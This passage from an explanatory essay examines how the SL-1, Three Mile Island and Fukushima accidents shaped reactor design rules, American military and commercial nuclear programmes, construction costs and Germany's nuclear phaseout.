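The stuck rod criterion addresses this problem by requiring a reactor to stay shut down with its most effective control rod fully withdrawn and all the others inserted. It is named for a rod that sticks outside the core when operators need it to drop, but it also applies to a rod that somebody pulls out.

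With every control rod inserted, a reactor is below critical by an amount called the shutdown margin. It stays below critical when any one rod is withdrawn only if withdrawing the most effective rod adds less reactivity than this margin.

SL-1 failed this test badly. Raising rod 9 to 20 inches took the core from its margin of about 2.9 per cent below critical to 2.4 per cent above. The rod could have been raised further, so it was worth at least 5.3 per cent. These figures combine estimates from two investigations that disagreed somewhat about the rod's strength. But both found that the core would become critical with rod 9 at around 17 inches, well short of fully withdrawn, which is enough to break the rule.

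Policy changed quickly. *Proving the Principle* (2024), Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site, recounts that Atomic Energy Commission member Robert Wilson discussed the accident at congressional hearings in June 1961. He said that in future designs, moving one rod would not be enough to make a reactor critical.

The rule remains in two sets of American requirements. The NRC's general design criteria, which date from 1971, require an adequate margin for malfunctions such as stuck rods. The standard operating limits for power reactors are more exact, defining shutdown margin on the assumption that the most effective rod is fully withdrawn.

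Designers usually meet the rule by using more control rods, so that each one has less effect on the reactor. This is easy in a large power reactor, which already has dozens of rods, but harder in a very small one, where each rod controls a large share of the core and every extra drive adds weight and moving parts. Even so, these drawbacks are probably small compared with the harm the rule prevents, and it would have stopped the SL-1 explosion.

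SL-1 went through the safety review of its day, including a hazard report that Argonne wrote in 1957, before the reactor started up. There is little sign that the laboratory hurried the design. Supervision was weaker once problems appeared. The commission's investigating board found that responsibility for continuing safety inspections was not clearly assigned within the commission's staff. The board thought that a clearer assignment might have prevented the accident, as Idaho National Laboratory also recounts.

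### Did SL-1 end the Army's programme?

The Army Nuclear Power Program continued after the explosion, although people sometimes say the explosion ended it. In *Army Reactor Program Regulatory Bases Supporting Army Regulation 50–7*, McDowell, Cabe and colleagues (2025) count eight reactors, beginning with a prototype at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, in 1957, and say the programme ran through the 1970s. Five of the eight first started up after the explosion. One of them, the truck-mounted ML-1, started up in Idaho in March 1961, less than three months after the explosion, so the accident cannot have caused a long stoppage across the programme.

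Three more reactors started up in 1962, at Fort Greely in Alaska, at a radar station in Wyoming and at McMurdo Station in Antarctica. The Army's last reactor was on a barge, the Sturgis, which supplied electricity to the Panama Canal Zone from 1968 to 1976. Its use there, starting seven years after the SL-1 explosion, suggests that the accident had not made the government unwilling to use small reactors.

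The accident may have done more harm to the development of SL-1's own type of reactor. SL-1 was a boiling water reactor, which sends steam from the core straight to the turbine. Combustion Engineering was using it to test parts for improved versions, but the Army never built another reactor of this type. That could be a result of the explosion or of the Army's greater experience with other designs.

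The programme as a whole was expensive. The Army built mostly one-off designs, each with its own spare parts and specially trained crew, so it never got the savings of mass production. It also had to compete with the Vietnam War for money in the late 1960s. Diesel generators could readily replace the reactors, and oil was cheap. The reactors at Fort Greely, McMurdo and Fort Belvoir all closed in 1972 or 1973, before the oil shock that began in October 1973.

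The Sturgis, a floating reactor, ran until 1976. By then the Canal Zone had other sources of electricity, and a single floating reactor was expensive to keep running. Cheap diesel doesn't explain its closure, because oil cost several times as much as it had three years earlier. Safety concerns also played some part in the closures. At McMurdo, a leak raised fears of cracking, and the Navy, which ran that reactor, decided against paying for a full inspection and repair. Strict safety standards probably hastened some closures by raising costs, but the Army's reactors would have struggled to compete with diesel even if SL-1 had never exploded.

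### Project Pele and Janus

The military is now building small reactors again. Project Pele is a 1.5-megawatt prototype that fits into four shipping containers. BWXT, the company building it in Virginia, delivered a full core of fuel to Idaho by December 2025. Power Magazine reported that the reactor would follow in 2026 and that testing would begin in 2027 at the earliest.

The Janus programme is meant to turn such prototypes into working power stations. In August 2026 the Army chose five companies and five bases, in Georgia, Kentucky, New York, North Carolina and Texas. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026) describes awards of up to $2.2 billion, paid only as the companies reach technical milestones. The Army expects the awards and private money together to pay for more than 20 reactors. The companies will own and run them, and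 the Army hopes they will also sell reactors to civilian buyers, which could bring the mass production that the first programme lacked.

Fuel may limit the pace. Jeff Waksman, a senior Army official, told Utility Dive that supplying more than 20 reactors could strain the country's small stock of the more highly enriched uranium they need. He expects the designs to use TRISO fuel, tiny uranium particles sealed in layers of carbon and ceramic. The layers are designed to hold radioactive material at temperatures that would destroy SL-1's aluminium plates, but the reactors still need a reliable way to shut down.

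Three authorities can approve an American reactor. The NRC licenses commercial reactors, the Department of Energy authorises those for research, and the armed forces issue permits for their own. Pele comes under the Department of Energy because it is a prototype at a national laboratory. The Janus reactors will need permits from the Army Reactor Office. Although private companies will own them, they don't need an NRC licence because the law exempts reactors that contractors run for a military mission, as the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Defense Nuclear Reactors and Grid Sales* explains.

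A section of the Atomic Energy Act lets the president authorise military reactors. President Kennedy used it in September 1961, eight months after the SL-1 explosion, to make the Defense Department responsible for the safety of these reactors, with the Atomic Energy Commission as adviser. McDowell and colleagues say that the directive reflected long-standing practice, which suggests it was not a reaction to the explosion.

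Janus therefore still needs approval, but from the Army rather than the NRC. This is a bypass only if the Army's review is weaker. The Army's 2016 regulation dealt mainly with one research reactor and the dismantling of old plants, so the Army has been drafting a new regulation that borrows from the NRC and other regulators. In *Basis for Dose and Reactor Safety Design Criteria*, Lowry and Thomas (2025) explain the reasoning behind the new regulation's radiation limits and design standards.

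The same department will want the electricity and judge whether the reactor is safe, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with SL-1. This arrangement has worked for the US Navy, which has overseen its own reactors since the 1950s without a reactor accident. But the Navy has a large specialist staff and decades of unbroken experience, whereas the Army last ran a power reactor in 1976.

A presidential order of May 2025 also requires the Army to have a reactor operating on an American base by 30 September 2028, 25 months after it chose the companies. At least two of the five companies have been testing reactors under a separate Department of Energy pilot for civilian designs. One of them, Radiant, received permission on 4 December 2026 to start its one-megawatt reactor in Idaho. Joule Post's *DOE Clears Radiant's 1 MW Kaleidos Microreactor for Startup at Idaho Lab* (2026) reports that the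 tests will end with 150 continuous hours at full power. The Army wants much more than that, since its reactors are meant to supply a base reliably for years.

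## Three Mile Island and the cost of American reactors

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a commercial power station in Pennsylvania, killed nobody, but it brought a long list of new requirements, whereas the SL-1 explosion, which killed three men, left one narrow design rule. Three Mile Island also helped turn the public against nuclear power, and no American utility ordered another reactor for almost 30 years. Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident, so it was only part of the reason the country's nuclear expansion ended, although people often treat it as the whole cause.

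### A valve that stuck open

The journalist Lanouette notes that Unit 2, the reactor that failed, had been in service for only 12 weeks. Its owners had spent about nine years building it and had obtained both of the usual licences, so they had not bypassed approval.

Like most American reactors, Unit 2 had two separate loops of water. Water in the first loop flowed through the core under high pressure, which stopped it from boiling. It passed its heat to the second loop, where water turned to steam and drove the turbine. A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so the core needs cooling even when the plant is shut down. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* sets out how that cooling failed:

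1. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have.
2. Pressure rose in the first loop, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.
3. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.
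4. No instrument measured how much water covered the core. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the first loop. That level was high, so they assumed that the core was covered, when in fact water was escaping through the valve.
5. Emergency pumps had started automatically. The operators feared that they would fill the pressurizer completely and cut the flow back. Later they also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate as the pressure dropped.
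6. The water level fell below the top of the core, and about half of the core melted.

The containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, held. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, report that less than 20 curies of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped. But for several days officials worried that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, and about 144,000 people left the area. The NRC then determined that the vessel had too little oxygen for the hydrogen to burn.

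The roughly two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was under 100 millirem, about as much as a local resident receives from natural sources in a year. Researchers followed the local population for two decades and found no increase in cancer they could attribute to the accident. In December 2003 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims of 2,000 people who had sued the plant's former owners. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the industry body NEI, the court ruled that they had not shown they received doses large enough to affect their health.

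Regulators and engineers had missed this kind of accident during approval because they expected a serious loss of coolant to start with a break in a large pipe, and paid much less attention to small faults that operators might make worse. As with Concorde's tyres, the warning signs appeared after certification. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned the rest of the industry.

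### New rules and a private inspectorate

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences after the accident. In February 1980 it let a new reactor in Tennessee begin low-power tests, and in August it issued a full-power licence to one in Virginia, ending a 17-month pause. Most existing reactors kept running, although the NRC ordered some to shut down for checks and changes. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) cites an estimate that these shutdowns removed 12 per cent of the industry's generating capacity in 1979. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island did not restart until 1985, according to Physics Today.

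A commission appointed by President Carter concluded that the NRC and the industry had been preoccupied with equipment and had neglected the people who ran it. The NRC's action plan of 1980 responded with changes in several areas:

- **Operators.** The NRC tightened training, testing and licensing, and encouraged the use of simulators. The number of training staff in the industry rose eightfold between 1979 and 1989.
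- **Control rooms and equipment.** Plants had to improve their instruments, relief valves and backup water supplies. Many of these requirements were backfits to existing or half-built reactors.
- **Emergency planning.** Plants must report significant events to the NRC immediately and rehearse their response several times a year. State and local authorities take part in some of the drills.
- **Inspection.** At least two NRC inspectors now work full time at each plant. The resident inspector programme began before the accident, in 1977, but the NRC expanded it afterwards.
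- **Shared experience.** The NRC set up an office to study malfunctions across all plants, which might have caught the earlier warnings.

The industry also created its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Each company had reason to care about the others' standards, because an accident at one plant had damaged them all. INPO evaluates plants, accredits training and spreads good practice. By the end of 1980, every American utility running or building a reactor had joined. In 1985, INPO had over 400 staff and a yearly budget of $44 million.

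### Shoreham and the price of a late change

A new safety requirement costs least when engineers know about it before they start designing. In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, the physicist Cohen (1990) describes how the NRC sometimes required more equipment inside a building's walls after they were already up, so crews had to chip out finished concrete. If two pipes clashed, a supervisor could no longer move one by a few inches until engineers at head office had recalculated the effects of vibration and earthquakes. Pipefitters and welders had to wait in the meantime.

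The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, became the best-known example of runaway costs. NRRI (1980), a research institute for utility regulators, already expected it to cost at least five times the first estimate. Lanouette puts the final bill at $4.2 billion after 12 years of construction.

An invented example on Shoreham's scale shows how a modest backfit could become so expensive. Suppose the owner has already spent $2 billion when a new rule requires extra cooling pipes. The pipes would have cost $10 million in the original design. Fitting them now means redesigning and removing finished work, which triples the cost to $30 million and delays the plant's opening by six months. At 12 per cent a year, financing the $2 billion over those six months costs about another $120 million.

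| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pipes included in the original design | $10 million |
| The same pipes fitted late, including rework | $30 million |
| Interest during the delay ($2 billion × 12% × ½ year) | $120 million |
| Total cost of the late change | $150 million |

The late change costs 15 times as much as the early one, and four-fifths of the total is interest. Inflation reduces the real cost, because the owner repays the loan in cheaper dollars. If prices are rising by 7 per cent a year, the real interest rate is nearer 5 per cent, the delay costs about $50 million, and the total is 8 times the original price.

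The calculation also assumes that the pipes delay the opening. If the plant would have been late anyway because of a strike or a missing pump, the backfit costs only $30 million. On a site with dozens of changes and problems at once, it is very hard to tell which one caused a particular month of delay. Much of the disagreement about how regulation affected American reactors results from this difficulty.

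Cohen says that opponents also delayed Shoreham's construction permit by three years, with hearings that included long readings from newspapers. New York's utility regulator ruled that about $1.4 billion of the company's spending on the plant had been imprudent.

The plant never supplied electricity commercially, and Three Mile Island's role in that is much clearer. Under the new emergency rules, the owner needed a workable evacuation plan, but Suffolk County refused to take part in one. The NRC eventually granted a licence anyway. By then the governor opposed the plant, and the state offered to buy it for $1 and dismantle it. Local opposition predated the accident, but the emergency planning rule let opponents keep a finished plant closed for years.

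### Three ways of measuring the damage

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports their main American result. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident and finished afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. The cost figures are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction, so the increase reflects extra labour, materials and redesign rather than borrowing.

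This before-and-after comparison has two weaknesses. The first is that costs were already rising steeply before the accident. Among the 48 reactors that the Cato Institute counts as finished before it, costs rose by 187 per cent between those begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. If that trend had continued, a reactor begun five years later would have cost about 2.9 times as much even without the accident, which is roughly the entire difference that Lovering and her colleagues found.

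The other weakness is that the comparison sorts reactors by when they were finished. Of two reactors begun in the same year, the one built faster was more likely to be finished before the accident in March 1979. Slower projects usually cost more, so some of the reactors finished after the accident would have cost more than the earlier group even without it.

High costs were not inevitable after the accident. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* cites St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. The most expensive reactors of the period cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

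Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, object to leaving interest out of construction costs, since a buyer has to pay it. They agree that the accident raised costs through new rules and through longer construction, which made financing more expensive. By that reasoning, the 2.8 figure is too low. But they caution against overemphasising the accident, because the industry already faced other serious problems.

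In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) divided the estimated cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 categories and compared the figures for 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 per cent of the increase. The reactor design had stayed the same, so a more elaborate reactor cannot be the main explanation.

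This kind of accounting shows where the money went but cannot by itself explain why, because a supervisor's salary is recorded the same way whether he is dealing with a new rule or with his own company's disorganization. To find the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues built a more detailed model of the containment building. They traced about 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety oversight interfering directly with construction.

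IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) applies the 30 per cent figure to whole plants. The calculation does not support this, because the containment building costs it modelled were only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total. For the building itself, 30 per cent is probably too low, because safety was also one reason for its redesign and for slower work on site.

The most direct sign of the accident's effect in this study is a sharp drop between 1979 and 1980 in the amount of steel and concrete that crews installed per hour. From 1976 to 1987, this measure of productivity fell by 40 per cent for steel and 50 per cent for concrete. The timing of the sharp drop suggests that the accident slowed work on construction sites beyond the older trend.

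Rust and Rothwell studied reactors that were already operating, which avoids the problem of construction costs. They treated the accident as a natural experiment, an unexpected event that changed the rules for everyone at once. Using monthly records for 116 reactors, they compared the years before the accident with 1984 to 1993, leaving out the transition in between. In their model, an operator decides each month whether to run the reactor, stop it for maintenance or refuelling, or close it for good. They estimated the profits that would make the operators' actual decisions sensible. By this estimate, the change in regulation reduced owners' expected profits from continuing to run their plants by more than 90 per cent.

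Changes in refuelling schedules show how the model works. Refuelling stops lasted a median of 8.3 weeks in the years before the accident and 14.7 weeks in 1983, partly because of new inspections. A reactor that runs for *O* months and then stops for *R* months can be available for at most *O*/(*O* + *R*) of the time. With a 2-month stop, that is 83 per cent if the reactor runs for 10 months and 92 per cent if it runs for 22. Longer stops therefore gave operators a reason to refuel less often, and the usual planned interval rose from 12 months to 18.

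The new regime covered every American reactor, so Rust and Rothwell had no unaffected group for comparison. It also went beyond safety rules, as state utility commissions became much less willing to let companies pass nuclear costs on to customers. In the 1980s they refused about $14 billion of such costs, compared with $0.7 billion for other kinds of plant. Reactors were also ageing, and fossil fuels were getting cheaper. The 90 per cent figure is good evidence that running a reactor became much less profitable, but the NRC's response to the accident can account for only part of that loss.

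### Orders had already dried up

Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, the last full year before the accident, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Every reactor ordered after 1974 was later cancelled. The March 1979 accident cannot have caused this collapse in orders, which was almost complete by the end of 1978.

Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock. Utilities that had ordered reactors to meet the old growth rate no longer needed all of them. Power Magazine's *The Big Picture* notes that they were also finding it harder to borrow. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

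Costs had been rising for even longer. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that found an increase of 15 to 20 per cent in the year to March 1968. Regulation was also growing quickly before any American power reactor had suffered a well-known meltdown. The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. A court ruling in 1971 also required the government to review each plant's environmental effects much more thoroughly.

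*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) makes the strongest case for blaming the accident. It reports that companies abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident. Abandoning a half-built reactor can waste billions of dollars, far more than is lost by cancelling one before construction begins, so the later cancellations suggest a much deeper loss of confidence. But reactors ordered in the boom of the early 1970s were half-built by 1980, and many would have exceeded demand even without the accident.

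They also estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today without the accident. Their method compares the country with a weighted mix of other countries that had similar trends in reactor construction before 1979. This probably exaggerates the accident's effect by including consequences of an earlier collapse in new orders. A reactor ordered in 1973 might not open until the 1980s, so construction figures for 1979 still looked healthy long after orders had collapsed.

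### Rules, managers or money

Cohen accepts that the decline began before the accident, but he still blames regulation for it. A large plant finished in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million, while one of the same size finished in 1983 cost $1.7 billion. General prices rose only 2.2-fold over the decade, so the real cost rose about four and a half times. Cohen estimates that tighter rules doubled the labour and materials in a plant, and doubled the cost again by lengthening construction from 7 years to 12. He argues that the NRC was responding to public anxiety rather than new evidence, and that it never withdrew early requirements that later experience showed to be unnecessary.

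He attributes little of this to the accident itself. He says improvements based on its lessons added only a few per cent to costs, though he also thinks the NRC introduced other rules faster afterwards. IFP's estimate is higher, at 10 per cent more labour and 15 per cent more materials for a new plant. Neither estimate is nearly enough to explain a fourfold increase.

Critics of the ratchet argument blame managers instead. Duke Power finished its McGuire 2 reactor for $932 per kilowatt, while Shoreham cost more than $5,000, although both companies built in the same period under the same regulator. Cohen replies that costs rose steeply even at the best companies. Duke's plants of the mid-1980s cost almost ten times as much per kilowatt as those it had finished in 1973 and 1974, and its managers are unlikely to have become that much worse.

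Interest rates complicate Cohen's calculation. He reports that inflation and interest multiplied the basic cost of a plant by 1.17 if it was begun in 1967 and by 3.2 if it was begun in 1980. The multiplier grew partly because construction took longer and partly because inflation had risen from 4 to 12 per cent a year. Five extra years of construction would have added much less at the interest rates of the 1960s. The NRC also didn't cause all of the delay, since utilities deliberately slowed some projects when they were short of cash or didn't need the electricity yet.

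Coal plants are a useful comparison because they faced the same inflation, construction wages and weak demand. Cohen gives annual cost increases from 1976 to 1988, before interest, for coal plants, typical nuclear plants and a small group of the cheapest nuclear plants. General inflation averaged 5.7 per cent.

| Type of plant | Annual cost increase | Rise over 12 years after inflation |
|---|---|---|
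| Typical nuclear | 13.6% | about 140% |
| Cheapest nuclear | 8.4% | about 35% |
| Coal | 7.7% | about 25% |

General economic conditions therefore explain only a small part of the cost increase at typical nuclear plants. But costs at the cheapest nuclear plants rose only slightly faster than at coal plants. Those nuclear plants had to satisfy the NRC too, so the existence of strict rules cannot explain why costs rose so much more at typical ones. Cohen attributes the difference to changes made during construction, which hit some projects much harder than others. This is plausible, and the quality of management could also explain much of the difference, since some companies coped with changes better than others. Some of the cheapest plants may also have been lucky.

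A 1980 survey of construction workers points to the same mixture of causes. IFP reports that workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 to overcrowding and poor coordination between crews, and 5.75 to redoing work. Redoing work, the loss most closely connected with new rules, was the smallest of the three. Late design changes can also leave a crew without the right parts, but much of the waiting probably came from ordinary bad planning.

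Other countries also knew about Three Mile Island, yet Pielke shows that France kept building its standard reactors in roughly 65 to 90 months during the late 1970s and early 1980s, with only modest cost increases within each series. South Korea's costs fell for 25 years. Koomey and colleagues distrust both sets of figures, because the French accounts left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs and nobody has independently audited the Korean ones. Even so, the large difference in construction times suggests that the accident did the most damage where companies were building many different designs and regulators could keep changing the requirements.

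The accident therefore explains very little of the fall in orders. It probably explains a substantial part of the extra cost of reactors that were half-built in 1979, and some of the cancellations that followed. It may also have prevented a recovery. In a 1980s review of the industry, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that some nuclear plants were producing cheap and reliable electricity but that no utility would seriously consider ordering a new one. Without the accident, a few utilities might have ordered reactors again once interest rates fell, although most had more generating capacity than they needed.

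### Safer plants that ran for longer

American reactors became much more reliable after the accident. Rust and Rothwell report that the average plant had 7.4 automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and 1.6 in 1990. The average time between unplanned stoppages doubled, from 26 days to 53. Each stoppage lasted longer, though, because operators spent more time investigating and fixing the cause.

Greater reliability also raised output. Poberejsky and Gex note that American reactors produced only about 60 per cent of their maximum possible output until 1985, but 90 per cent by 2000, which meant about 50 per cent more electricity from the same plants. National nuclear output more than doubled between the accident and 1990, mostly because companies finished reactors they had already started. They began almost no new projects during that period.

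INPO and the new training rules probably deserve much of the credit, because they addressed how people ran the plants. But at the same time, operators were gaining experience, manufacturers were making more reliable fuel, and state commissions had begun to penalise companies whose reactors stood idle. Rust and Rothwell conclude that it is practically impossible to separate the effect of the NRC's rules from that of these other changes using the industry's record over time.

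It is harder still to tell whether the rules prevented another meltdown. In 1986 the NRC estimated a 12 per cent chance of a severe accident at an American plant over the next 20 years. None happened, but the estimate already implied an 88 per cent chance of that. Two decades without a severe accident are therefore weak evidence that any particular rule worked.

Some rules may have made plants less safe. Nichols and Wildavsky interviewed NRC staff in the 1980s for *Nuclear Power Regulation* and found several cases where one safety measure interfered with another. For example, engineers fitted devices called snubbers to protect pipes from earthquakes, and one inspector complained that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000". Snubbers can fail, and they stiffen pipes, which adds stress each time the reactor heats up or cools down. Backfits in older plants also crowded small buildings, so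 workers spent longer on each inspection and received more radiation. During the accident at Three Mile Island, security checks slowed the arrival of experts who were needed inside.

These examples suggest that the benefits of the new rules varied widely, though they do not show that the rules did more harm than good overall. Better training and reliable indicators of whether a valve was closed addressed faults that had just destroyed a reactor, and they cost little compared with the plant. A plant's thousandth snubber guarded against a much less likely event, and adding it during construction could delay the plant's opening.

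## Fukushima and Germany's nuclear phaseout

German law had required a nuclear phaseout since 2002, but the government postponed it three months before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. The accident led Germany to shut seven reactors within days and set closing dates for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023. Because the phaseout predated the accident, Germany is a less clear case of an accident ending a country's use of a technology than it appears.

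### What failed in Japan

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast. The three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, so diesel generators started to power the cooling pumps. About 50 minutes later a tsunami some 14 metres high swept over the site, which its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of less than 6 metres. The water flooded most of the generators and the electrical switchgear, much of which stood in basements. Without cooling, the fuel in all three reactors melted over the next few days, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded, wrecking three reactor buildings.

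About 150,000 people left the area. The Japanese government has attributed one lung cancer death to radiation and more than 2,000 deaths to the hardships of the evacuation.

Nobody had rushed the plant. Its first reactor had been running for 40 years, and a month before the accident regulators had approved it to run for another ten. In 2008, long after the original approval, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but the company asked for more studies instead of improving its defences, and nobody acted on the warning in time. The accident is therefore good evidence about how owners and regulators treat ageing machines, but very little evidence about the danger of haste or of a bypass.

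### The phaseout before Fukushima

Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens came to power in 1998 promising to end nuclear power. It reached a deal with the big utilities in June 2000, signed it a year later and made it law in April 2002. The law banned new nuclear power stations and gave each existing reactor a quota of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. Owners could transfer quotas from older reactors to newer ones. At normal output, the last reactor would have closed around 2022.

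Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats kept the phaseout but postponed it. A law that took effect in December 2010 gave eight more years to each of the seven oldest reactors and 14 more to each of the other ten. The extension averaged about 12 years per reactor and would have kept the last one open until about 2036. The Social Democrats and Greens promised to repeal it if they returned to power.

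### March to August 2011

On 14 March, three days after the earthquake, Merkel suspended the extension and announced a three-month moratorium. The seven oldest reactors shut down. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service because of technical faults. Courts later ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it ordered the two Biblis reactors to shut down, partly because it had not consulted their owner, RWE.

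Baden-Württemberg, a state with four reactors, voted on 27 March. Merkel's party had governed there since 1953. It remained the largest party, but the Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24 per cent and formed a government with the Social Democrats, under Germany's first Green state premier.

The government announced the moratorium before the election defeat, but may have done so because it feared losing. According to leaked minutes, the economics minister told industrialists that the coming state elections had put pressure on the government. Merkel said that such an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. Both motives may have contributed. The defeat made it much harder to restart the old reactors when the moratorium ended.

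Merkel also sought advice from two panels. The Reactor Safety Commission, a body of technical experts, reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and loss of power. The Ethics Commission, whose members included academics, politicians and church leaders, concluded that Germany could and should replace nuclear power with less risky sources within ten years. The government therefore closed the reactors because of a judgement about which risks a society should accept, not because of a newly discovered fault. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, adds that nobody carried out a cost-benefit assessment to support the decision, though the authorities expected the public to accept it.

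On 30 June the Bundestag, the federal parliament, approved the phaseout by 513 votes to 79. Most of the opponents wanted a faster exit. The law took effect in August and permanently closed the eight idle reactors (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). It set fixed closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

Those dates stayed in place until Russia cut gas supplies to Europe in 2022. The Free Democrats, by then in a coalition with the Social Democrats and Greens, wanted to keep the last three reactors running into 2024, while the Greens would agree only to keep two of them as a short-term reserve. In October, Chancellor Olaf Scholz overruled both parties and let all three run until 15 April 2023 on the fuel they already had.

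### How much the accident changed

The expected date of the last closure moved as follows:

| Decision | Expected last closure |
|---|---|
| Phaseout law, 2002 | about 2022 |
| Extension, 2010 | about 2036 |
| Phaseout law, 2011 | end of 2022 |
| Gas crisis extension, 2022 | 15 April 2023 |

Fukushima brought the end of German nuclear power forward by about 14 years compared with the 2010 law, but hardly changed the date set by the 2002 law. Seven of the eight reactors closed in 2011 would probably have used up their original quotas within about two years anyway, unless their owners had transferred more quota from other plants.

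The compensation paid to the owners is one measure of the difference. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2011 law, but ruled that the government owed the owners some compensation for the 2002 quotas they could no longer use and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities €2.43 billion, including €1.43 billion to Vattenfall and €880 million to RWE. In return, the utilities dropped their lawsuits, including a claim that Vattenfall had taken to international arbitration.

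About €2.3 billion of this was for unused quotas, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, which implies roughly 69 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. By this measure, the 2011 law eliminated only about six months of the nuclear output that the 2002 law would have allowed, at the 2010 rate of production.

WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, estimates a loss 16 times as large, 1,100 TWh between 2011 and March 2026, which is close to two years of Germany's total electricity demand. But it assumes every reactor would have stayed open throughout, which no German law had allowed since 2002. Even under the 2010 extension, most of the older reactors would have closed by around 2020.

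The accident's effect depends on whether the 2010 extension would have survived without it. It might have, since Merkel governed until 2021, but from 2013 she again needed the Social Democrats as partners, and they would probably have demanded that she shorten it. Fukushima therefore probably shortened the newer reactors' operation by several years, and perhaps by more than a decade. It also led Merkel's party and the Free Democrats to support the phaseout, which left no large party defending the reactors.

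### The cost in coal smoke

The best-known estimate of the phaseout's cost comes from the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records to predict how much each plant would generate under given conditions. They then used the model to estimate what would have happened if the closed reactors had kept running, and put a value on the extra fuel, carbon emissions and air pollution from the closures.

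Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, sets out average yearly figures that match an earlier version of their work:

| Source | With phaseout (TWh) | Without phaseout (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | 0 |
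| Net exports | 17.2 | 27.4 | −10.2 |

Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost nuclear output. Generation from lignite rose much less, probably because lignite plants were cheap to run and already operated most of the time. Germany also exported less electricity. Wholesale prices rose by only about 4 per cent, so electricity buyers bore little of the cost directly.

The same figures imply about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, roughly 900 of them from hard coal. In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost of the phaseout at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because of these deaths. They concluded that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phaseout was worthwhile.

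A rough calculation partly supports them. If another accident on Fukushima's scale would cost €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima itself, the closed reactors would have to cause one every 25 to 67 years to justify spending €3 billion to €8 billion a year on the phaseout. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years and had two accidents with very large releases of radioactive material, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one every 700 years, so the risk would have to be at least ten times higher to justify the phaseout. However, if an accident in a densely populated part of Germany cost €2 trillion, the phaseout would come close to breaking even at the lower estimate of its cost.

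Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the question the economists asked. He told Grist that everyone already knew coal was probably more harmful than nuclear power. He thought it was more important to ask how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels.

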